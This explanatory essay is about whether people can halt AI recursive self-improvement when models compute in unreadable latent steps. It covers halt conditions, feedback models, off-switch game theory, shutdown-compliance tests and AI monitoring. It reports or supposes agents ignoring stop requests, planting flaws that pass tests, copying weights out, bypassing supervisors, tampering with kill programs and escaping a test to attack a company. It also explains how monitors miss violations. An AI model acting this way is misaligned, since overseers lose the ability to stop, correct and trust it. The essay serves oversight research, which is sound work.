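# Halting recursive self-improvement in AI when the intermediate computation cannot be read

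## The improvement loop and the power to interrupt it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces the idea to Good's argument about an "intelligence explosion" and to Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", hypothetical programs that rewrite themselves. The idea remained theoretical for decades, but companies such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) now use their own models every day to write the code and run the experiments used to develop the next models.

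The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has a broad and a narrow sense. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on how the company uses AI in its own research, defines RSI broadly as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. In that sense, it is already happening. In the narrow sense, a system designs and develops its own successor with no human involved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this "full" recursive self-improvement, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent it. The broad sense is more useful to anyone who may have to halt the process, because many of the chances to do so come while people still do part of the work.

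The improvement loop is the whole system of models, people, code, experiments, training and computers that carries out recursive self-improvement (RSI). Interrupt authority is the recognised right to halt that loop, together with the technical means, information and time to do so.

### One turn of the loop

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Inference means running the model with its weights fixed. Training changes the weights. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It checks the state of its task, takes an action such as running code, and repeats these steps until a stopping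 condition is met.

One turn of the loop starts with a model that a company already has. Working as an agent, the model proposes a change to how the company trains its models, writes the code for it, tries it on small models, compares the results with the old method and keeps what works. Staff or other agents put the successful changes into the recipe for a large training run, which produces new weights. After testing the new model, the company adds it to its research tools, and the next turn starts with a more capable model.

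Andrej Karpathy's experiment of March 2026 shows most of one turn of the improvement loop at small scale. Karpathy, an AI researcher who has since joined Anthropic, had built Nanochat, a chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, and had cut its training time to just over two hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, he then had an agent called Autoresearch take over the work. Without his intervention, training time fell to one hour and 48 minutes after two days, and to one hour and 39 minutes after five more. The agent had found better starting values and widened the stretch of text that the model attends to, among other mundane fixes that he had missed.

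The last step is missing, though, because the faster Nanochat did not take over the research, and a model of GPT-2's class could not have done so. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve went further in 2025, when it found better ways to multiply matrices and so sped up the training of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out, so the loop did close in that case.

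### Three cycles, one inside another

Three different things go round in this arrangement, at very different speeds.

| Cycle | What one pass feeds into the next | What lasts afterwards | Rough time for one pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recursion round | The model's internal numbers | Nothing beyond the current task | Fractions of a second |
| Research cycle | Code, experimental results, notes | Better code and new findings | Minutes to days |
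| Model generation | A new model, put to work on research | New weights | Weeks to months |

A recursion round is one pass of a repeated computation whose result becomes the next pass's input. It can be written as *h*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ₖ, *x*; *w*), where *x* is the question, *h*ₖ is the vector (list of numbers) that the model holds after *k* rounds, and *w* is the weights, which are the same in every round. When a model works like this without writing its steps out as text, it is doing latent computation. Chain of thought, the text that a model writes for itself while working towards an answer, gives people a partial view of what the model is doing, but each round of latent computation leaves only a vector and no text to read. Engineers can also connect several agents so that they pass such vectors to each other.

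Recursive computation within a single answer matters to RSI when its output is used in research, for instance as a change to training code. It is not by itself self-improvement, because a model can go through a thousand rounds on one question and be unchanged when it gets the next one. Extra rounds need not improve the answer either. Chen and colleagues cite an influential result by Huang and others that language models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and sometimes make it worse. That result concerns models revising written reasoning, so it doesn't settle how well latent rounds work.

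A research cycle, which changes code and knowledge but not the weights of the agent doing the work, can be quick. Hindustan Times reports that models need around 30 minutes for jobs that would take a person hours, such as coding, debugging and monitoring an experiment.

Each model generation produces new weights, and this is the cycle in which the AI doing the research itself improves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts that METR's report lists three unreleased models whose training runs ended in July, in August–September and in September–October. The models were therefore finished a month or two apart. Building each one may take longer, because runs can overlap, but the gap indicates how often a better model could join the loop.

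The boundaries are not strict. In test-time training, a model's weights change during use in response to the current query or session. An agent can also rewrite its own harness, meaning the instructions, tools, stored memory and control code around the model. Chen and colleagues note that harness changes can accumulate indefinitely even though the model's weights stay the same. Checking only for weight changes is therefore too narrow a test for self-improvement, and it is safer to check what persists after the task ends.

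### Stopping a process without reading it

A person can stop a computation without understanding it, because it runs on machines that somebody controls. Killing the program or cutting the power works just as well when the intermediate steps are unreadable vectors as when they are plain English. But an observer who cannot read those steps may see no reason to intervene.

Suppose an agent spends forty minutes in latent computation on a change to the code that will score a future model during reinforcement learning, then submits two hundred lines that pass every test. The engineer on duty could have ended the process at any point with one command. But her screen would have looked the same if the agent had been working out how to plant a flaw that the tests miss. Stopping it would have lost computer time and taken up someone's afternoon, and she had no grounds for it, so she let the agent finish.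 Her power to stop the agent did no good because she could not tell whether to use it.

A company might also be able to read a model's reasoning but be unable to stop the model. This could happen if somebody copied the model's weights to machines outside the company's reach, and the model still wrote out every step of its reasoning in clear English that the company could see.

When the intermediate computation can't be read, the engineer can look for evidence in the agent's actions, in the code it submits, and in what a trained model can do. Or the company can adopt rules that don't depend on reading the computation, such as a cap on the number of rounds or a waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes the 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November 2026, which must pass before a new frontier model may help to improve later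 ones. Such rules give people time to investigate even when nobody suspects a problem, but they don't help people decide what to look for.

Agents may also produce more legible text and code than people can read, in which case a readable record helps an observer little more than an unreadable one would. How close the companies are to that point depends on how much of the research agents now do.

### How far the loop is closed

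Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic signal judges the changes while people audit the outcomes, and closed loops in which the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements. In nearly all the work they surveyed, a person audits the outcomes. They add that outsiders can see practice inside the leading companies, where the most advanced loops are likely to be, only through what those companies publish. The company figures are therefore important, but each measures something narrower than the overall automation of AI research.

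The most quoted figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic published in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If it takes up half the week and becomes eight times as fast, that week's work still takes 1/2 + 1/16 of a week, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

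Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate a researcher's output from the amount of code produced. Assuming that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, Kwa (2026) found that the gain from coding agents was more than a factor of two in every economic model he tried. He presents this as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

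Anthropic's data on AI-led research bear more directly on the question of autonomy. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from these data, which has Claude leading the company's internal research by the middle of 2027. The forecast is based on a short trend, and a person could still supervise research that Claude "leads".

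Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, agents had still put in less time than people. The ratio doesn't measure the quality of the work, but it affects how much of it people can read. A researcher who spent the whole day checking on agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

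According to OpenAI's November update, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. The rates vary widely with the kind of work: 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, 35% for launching training runs, and 79% for monitoring them. The monitoring rate matters for anyone with interrupt authority, who may have to stop a training run. If agents do the monitoring, that person may learn of a problem only through an agent.

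People at OpenAI still make the larger decisions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that opened the series, they set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Help Net Security adds that agents rarely did high-level planning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a study of the pace of AI development from outside the companies. The researchers saw internal benchmark scores and data on computing and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Their main public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which is Anthropic's version of an index maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, the composite has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in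 training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The figure is less precise than it looks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The figure also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the rest of the argument. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster.

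Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. Compared with a pace of roughly two, this means either that very little of a personal speed-up reaches the finished model or that people are bad at estimating their speed-up. Bad estimates may explain at least part of the gap. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that such surveys gave little evidence about overall risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

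Anthropic's earlier estimates were a little lower. Its August 2026 risk report publicly said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but still called a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. According to thezvi, the system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model) for two later Claude models gave factors of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.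 Because the estimates are so close to two and so uncertain, if a rule required a halt when research doubled in speed, its condition could be met for months before anyone agreed that it had been.

So far, these numbers reflect faster coding under human control. METR learned in its interviews that the acceleration came primarily from AI assistance and much less from autonomous work. Amodei wrote on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, though they might be able to "in the near future".

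But the objection is less decisive than it seems. METR had already faulted Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. In the autumn, METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data came in. Human control is also limited by the time and information people have. If models improve twice as fast but a safety review still takes six weeks, the models change twice as much during the review.

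## The conditions for a halt, and how to test them

A person with the authority to interrupt the loop can lose it in practice as the loop speeds up, because they can't react any faster. Speed is only one weak point. A halt depends on six conditions, and a company can test all of them before it needs to stop anything.

| Condition | A way to test it | An example of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody can observe the trigger | Plant a known fault and see who notices | The alarm relies on written reasoning that the model no longer produces |
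| The halt delay is shorter than the time to harm | Run an unannounced drill and time it from the planted fault to the last process stopping | The drill takes 20 hours and the harm takes three |
| The order reaches every running copy and its resources | Compare the list of known copies with the machines, accounts and access keys in use | One copy keeps running on a rented server |
| The system can't alter the stopping mechanism | Give a test agent the real agent's permissions and tell it to disable the stop | The agent can edit the program that would kill it |
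| There is a safe state to return to | Stop a real job halfway and restore the previous version | The old code comes back, but a changed scoring program stays in place |
| The decision-maker is free to act | Note whom the person on duty had to ask during the drill | Approval rests with someone whose product launch needs the run |

If any one of the six conditions fails, the loop keeps running. If each condition held with 90% probability, independently of the others, all six would hold 53% of the time.

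Some of these conditions also appear in research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from the 2015 requirements of Soares and colleagues, who wanted agents to tolerate or assist attempts to turn them off, and to tend to repair a broken shutdown button. Elliott Thornley's narrower version requires an agent to shut down when somebody presses the button, and to try neither to prevent nor to cause the press. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Carey and Everitt want the agent to keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when one would help, and want the shutdown itself to do no harm. A company would like its agents to behave in all these ways, but its plan for a halt should still work if they don't.

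The trigger for a halt needs to be defined more carefully than it usually is. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) claims to prove that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure can correctly judge every possible change. If the proof holds, no single procedure can reliably apply the rule "stop when the system starts improving itself" in every case. A company can use a narrower trigger, such as a fixed score on a fixed test, as long as it accepts that the test will miss whatever it doesn't measure.

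### Counting what finishes before the halt

The halt delay is the sum of the time to detect the problem (*d*), the time to decide (*h*) and the time to carry out the decision (*e*). If one cycle of the process lasts *T*, about (*d* + *h* + *e*) / *T* cycles finish during the delay.

In an invented case, a flawed change enters a company's research code at eight on Friday evening. Monitoring detects it at eight the next morning. The manager on call spends six hours reaching colleagues and deciding what to do, and engineers need two more to find and stop every job. The loop stops at four on Saturday afternoon, 20 hours after the change entered the code.

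In that time, a process with one-minute recursion rounds completes 1,200 of them. Experiment cycles of four hours complete five. A model generation of 60 days gets 1.4% of the way. So the same manager, equally diligent in every case, is far too slow to supervise rounds, too slow to catch a bad experiment before others build on it, and in plenty of time to keep the next model from being finished. (One minute is generous, too. A round that takes a tenth of a second would repeat 720,000 times.)

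If each experiment cycle makes the research 2% more productive, five cycles make it about 10% more productive (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.10). That may be tolerable, but each experiment may also build on the flawed one before it, leaving the engineers five layers of changes to undo. To halt within a single cycle, the company would have to notice the problem, decide to stop and carry out the order in under four hours. Carrying out the order already takes two, which leaves less than two hours to notice and decide on a Friday night. A limit fixed in advance, such as a maximum number of rounds, cuts the time needed for noticing and deciding almost to zero.

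Counting cycles measures how much the system changes, not how much harm it does. Suppose the flaw lets an agent copy a terabyte of model weights to an outside machine over a one-gigabit-per-second link. The transfer takes about two and a quarter hours. The halt comes long before the next model generation, but nearly 18 hours after the copy is complete.

The arithmetic also becomes unrealistic over longer periods. Sixty days contain 360 four-hour cycles, and a 2% gain in each would multiply productivity by about 1,250. That figure is not credible, because easy improvements run out, many changes that look good in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some gains don't help with research until there is a new model.

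### When gains feed back

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts those three effects into one model. Its central quantity is a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

*R* = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is the recursive gain, or how strongly extra AI capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. And σ measures how quickly progress gets harder as capability rises.

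To see what *R* does, imagine that a lucky discovery puts capability slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. Burtsev's equation for what happens to that lead is

ξ′(*t*) = −*v*σ ξ(*t*) + *v*χ*a* ξ(*t* − τ)

where *v* is the current speed of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement returns as better research. The first term shrinks the lead, because the easier discoveries are now used up. The second term adds to it, because the better system helps with later research, but only after the delay. If *R* is below 1 the lead fades, and if *R* is above 1 it grows. With *a* = 3, σ = 2 and χ = 0.5, for instance, *R* is 0.75. If the company gets better at turning AI-written research into finished models, so that χ rises to 0.8, *R* becomes 1.2, though no model has become any cleverer.

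The speed *v* multiplies both terms, so it drops out of the threshold. More computers or staff speed up progress but don't affect whether it feeds on itself. Once research is very fast, the delay τ limits progress, and the lead grows at a rate close to ln *R* / τ. Burtsev sets τ at half a year. At *R* = 1.2, the lead then doubles about every 1.9 years, however much the company spends, unless it shortens the delay.

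This makes speed alone a poor trigger for a halt. A company can advance quickly because it bought more chips, even with *R* well below 1. When *R* is just above 1, the lead grows so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the formula gives an *R* that starts at 0.75 and never rises above about 1.06, yet AI reaches broad competence (labelled AGI) in 12.9 years instead of 24. In his most extreme scenario, going from AGI to a much higher level (labelled ASI) takes 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without feedback. A six-week safety review would take about a quarter of those 0.45 years.

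Burtsev tuned the baseline to surveys of expert opinion and picked the other values to show different kinds of behaviour, so these dates aren't forecasts. He says existing evidence doesn't separate *a*, χ and σ, so nobody can currently measure *R* and halt when it passes 1. The model is more useful for showing which changes matter. A longer delay before new models join the research slows self-amplifying growth, and a smaller χ can end it. Growth can also end on its own as progress gets harder, then resume when a new method makes further progress possible.

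Burtsev's extension to several companies is relevant to how many of them a halt must cover. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and shared tools. Neither is self-amplifying alone, but the pair has a combined *R* of 1.1. If one stops, the other's *R* falls to 0.7. Ending the exchange between them would also lower each company's *R* to 0.7, without stopping either.

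### Is the loop like a reactor?

The essay *Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026) argues that recursive self-improvement stays controllable for the same reason a nuclear reactor does. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that split other atoms. Each generation of this chain takes well under a thousandth of a second, which is too fast for any operator or mechanical control rod. But a small share of the neutrons, well under 1%, come out some seconds later from the decaying fragments. Operators run the reactor so that the immediate neutrons can't quite sustain the chain without the late ones. Power then changes over seconds, slowly enough for people and machines to respond. A reactor that no longer needs the late neutrons is "prompt critical", and the rods are too slow to control it.

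Pesce compares late neutrons to three sources of delay in AI development: the months that training takes, the years needed to build chip plants and power stations, and the human approval required before work goes ahead. He concludes that control lasts only while those in charge can respond faster than the system changes.

The mathematics partly supports him, because a delay inside the feedback path also limits how fast growth can go in Burtsev's model. In that model, the AI equivalent of prompt criticality would be a loop that improves through changes to code, tools and stored instructions alone, without waiting for a new AI model. If *R* were still 1.2 but the delay were four hours instead of half a year, a lead would double in about 15 hours. When the loop in the invented case stopped after 20 hours, the lead would have grown to about two and a half times its original size.

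There is little sign of such a loop so far. Zhang and colleagues report in their review that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly, but that finding covers only existing systems. In a reactor, the physics of uranium fixes the delay of the late neutrons, so operators can keep relying on it. Pesce concedes that every delay on his AI list depends on circumstances that could change, since researchers are building systems that learn during use and competition rewards companies that drop the signatures. Reactor operators also know where the dangerous line is and have instruments that measure their distance from it, whereas nobody has measured *R* for AI.

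Pesce proposes insurance as a remedy, because a premium can change faster than a law. He would have insurers ask how many months separate one generation of a system from the next, and how many people can refuse to approve the next version. These questions are also useful for checking whether a halt is possible. A high premium might stop a company from removing its delays, but it won't stop a loop that is already running.

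Another difference from a nuclear reactor is that an agent able to change files and permissions might interfere with the program meant to stop it, whereas neutrons don't interfere with control rods.

### Why an agent might leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason not to disable its off switch. The agent's goal is to satisfy its human supervisor's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The supervisor, who knows how good the action is, then either allows it or switches the agent off.

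Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the supervisor allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent does best to leave the switch alone, because the supervisor presses it only when the action would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that, with a rational supervisor who knows the action's value, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

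Supervisors make mistakes, though. The following step is arithmetic on the invented numbers, using the form of a model by Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, in which the human decides correctly only with some probability. Call it *p*. Waiting is now worth

0.6 × 10*p* − 0.4 × 10(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 4

which beats acting at once only if *p* is greater than 0.6. That threshold is the same as the agent's own confidence that the action is good, and with equal stakes on both sides it always will be. An agent that is 95% sure has a reason to wait only for a supervisor who is right more than 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch.

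Unreadable computation lowers *p*. If the engineer who received two hundred lines of code that passed every test has only the tests to go on, she may as well approve everything. Waiting for her is then worth 2, the same as the agent gets by ignoring her. If she could read enough of the reasoning to catch half the bad changes while still approving the good ones, waiting would be worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that a fallible human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That is reasonable if she can see the stakes, but they may be visible only in the hidden steps.

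When an AI and its supervisor each know something the other doesn't, waiting for the supervisor may not be worthwhile, even if the supervisor is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues show this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) with an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new type. The four combinations are equally likely.

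| User's system | Old-type code | New-type code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

An assistant that always waits earns an average of 1, because the user's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. If it runs old-type code without asking and waits only with the new type, the average rises to 7/4, so it bypasses her half the time for her own benefit. Garber and colleagues found that the assistant can leave every decision to her if it can pass on everything it has observed. Partial fixes are less reliable, and in some cases giving the human more information makes the AI defer less. A company that makes part of a model's reasoning readable therefore can't assume that the model will have more reason to wait.

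The supervisor may also ignore a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) works through an example in which a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The floor operator, who can't see the sensor data, puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. She values a safe grasp at +430 and a dangerous one at −840, so she expects the grasp to be worth +49 and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. The robot expects this and, because asking carries a penalty, goes ahead without asking and pulls the stack down. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she would stop it. The people running an improvement loop should therefore settle in advance what an alarm means. If an agent's request for review pauses the job automatically, the job pauses even when the manager believes everything is probably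 fine.

All these results concern agents that share the supervisor's aims. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an agent which treats its goal as settled can have an incentive to disable the off switch, since it has nothing to learn from the human's use of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that an agent might also disable the switch if it can find out what the human wants in some other way, and then decide what to do once it has the answer. An agent with access to a company's files and messages could look there. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to repeated decisions, where the incentive to accept oversight comes from the rewards the agent learns. It therefore makes sense to measure how real models respond to a stop request.

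### What current models do when told to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded agent sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven current models. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real software developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, had the highest failure rate over a whole set of tasks, at 11.7%.

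Those rates are low for one agent, but the chance that at least one agent carries on grows with the size of the fleet. If 100 agents each ignored a request with a probability of 0.8%, independently, that chance would be 55%. At 3.6% it would be 97%. An agent that carried on might not say so. On the programming tasks, most of the non-compliant responses contained only the next command, with no refusal or request for delay. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine.

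Without a signature, a model may ignore genuine stop requests or obey fake ones. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature, Claude Fable 5 went from ignoring no genuine requests on the harder set of tasks to ignoring 23%, though it stopped for only one of 32 fake requests hidden in the files it was reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of the genuine requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes. If a company's safety monitors obey such fakes, an outsider who can add a line of text to a file they read also has a kind of interrupt authority.

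The programming tests replayed old sessions without executing any commands, so they measure how a model replies to a request to stop, not whether it would tamper with a program that kills its process. Such a program is a better way to stop an agent than a request. It should run outside the agent's reach, under permissions the agent doesn't have, and work without the agent's agreement. A request can come first if there is time for the agent to save its work.

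### What an agent learns from interruptions

An outside mechanism can still change an agent's later behaviour if the agent is learning while people interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for the outdoor job falls from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. An agent could learn in the same way to avoid whatever tends to get it stopped, including a monitor.

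Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that one standard learning method, Q-learning, has this property and that another, Sarsa, lacks it. Both keep a running estimate *Q* of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. After an action with reward *r*, they move the estimate towards

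Q-learning: *r* + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: *r* + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose *r* is 0, γ is 0.9 and the best next action is worth 1, but the operator forces a stop worth 0. Q-learning records 0.9, as if the stop had never happened. Sarsa records 0 and marks down the action that led there. The repair is small: Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action the agent would have chosen, instead of the one the operator forced. Simply deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data isn't a safe substitute, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

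"Safely Interruptible Agents" extends the proof to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This result answers, at least in theory, the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. No one could build the idealised agent, because its calculations are uncomputable.

The proofs behind the guarantee rely on the agent ignoring some early presses of the button, because an agent that is always interrupted in a certain situation never learns what would have happened there. For Q-learning, one permitted schedule has the button working 99% of the time after 10,000 visits to a situation. For the idealised agent, the schedule in the proof has it working about 93% of the time after a million steps. A company that needs its first press to work can't use such a schedule, so the guarantee doesn't apply to its agent.

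The Q-learning and Sarsa proofs also need a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can't make an irreversible mistake. The results hold only in the limit of endless learning. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether the results carry over to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses such methods. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers wrote a correct reward function. In an improvement loop, agents may have written the scoring code, and a fault in it may be the reason for the halt.

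Safe interruptibility can also make a clean stop harder, because an agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted has no reason to keep its work in a state that someone can safely abandon. Orseau and Armstrong left open the problem of scheduled interruptions, which an agent should prepare for and which may need a completely different solution. Until someone solves it, the company has to create the safe state itself by saving versions that the agent can't change and practising going back to them.

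## What can be inspected while the system runs

A company with a tested stop command and a clean version to go back to still needs someone to notice when to halt. While an agent works, its operators can inspect the text it writes, the numbers inside the model, the actions it takes and the computing resources it uses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

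| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can leave hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | Plans, doubts and intentions that the model writes down | Anything the model works out without writing |
| Activations (the model's internal numbers) | Patterns that researchers have learned to recognise | Patterns that nobody has linked to a meaning |
| Actions and outputs | Commands run, files changed, messages sent | The purpose of an action that looks ordinary |
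| Resource use | How long a job runs and how much computing and network traffic it uses | What the computation is for |

Resource use is always present as a signal because an agent can't compute without it, but it is the least informative of the four signals. To process one token (a word or part of a word), a simple language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. If an engineer measures four times as many, the model may be repeating its layers before it writes each token. The measurement would be the same whether the model was checking a proof or planning to copy its own weights.

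### Turning signals into alarms

Since staff can't read everything that agents produce, companies use a second AI model as a monitor. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. Whether a person gets the chance to order a halt then depends largely on whether the monitor misses violations or raises alarms over ordinary work.

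*Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, combines both kinds of mistake into one score:

g-mean² = (share of violations flagged) × (share of ordinary work left alone)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 even though it catches every violation, and a monitor that flags nothing also scores 0. A monitor that catches 80% of violations and flags 1% of ordinary work scores 0.79.

A monitor that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of other actions may be useless as a trigger for a halt. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of which are violations. The monitor would catch eight of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 126 would be genuine. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours of work a day. If the company halted automatically at every alarm, it would halt about a thousand times a day, and somebody would soon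 turn the alarm off.

The score also depends on knowing what the model really did, which is possible only in a constructed test. In one common design, researchers add something to a question, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the addition changed the answer. But a model's answers also vary by chance between attempts. If chance caused the change, the monitor is penalized for missing an influence that didn't exist. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released a correction called cross-fit filtering. Cross-fitting generally means choosing the questions using one part of the data and scoring the monitor on another, so that the same chance results don't affect both steps.

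An accurate alarm can still come too late. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), in June OpenAI was monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but reviews arrived about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week, and a risk score could appear after the code was in use. In the earlier example of a terabyte transfer, more than a fifth of the weights would have been copied out before an alarm that came after 30 minutes.

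In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its monitoring. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the flagship model of September, describes a system that monitors all internal tool use and pages people who can stop the work. The time they take to respond still counts towards the halt delay. AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents under test acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made before resuming the tests.

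### Why written reasoning was so informative

Chain-of-thought monitoring worked because models could not do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., July 2025) made this argument, and its authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results move up the stack, and later tokens can draw on results from earlier ones, but a result can return to a lower layer only if the model writes a token, which then becomes part of the input.

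A model with 100 layers can take about 100 steps in sequence before it has to write something. A calculation of 10,000 steps, each building on the last, has to pass through the text about 100 times. Korbak and colleagues expected that an AI would need sophisticated planning to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack or to copy out its own weights unnoticed. Some of that planning would then appear in the text, where a monitor could read it.

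This doesn't cover harm that takes little reasoning. It also guarantees only that long reasoning has to go through the text, not that the text will be clear. A post about *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes the approach as a medium-term measure that might not scale to superintelligence.

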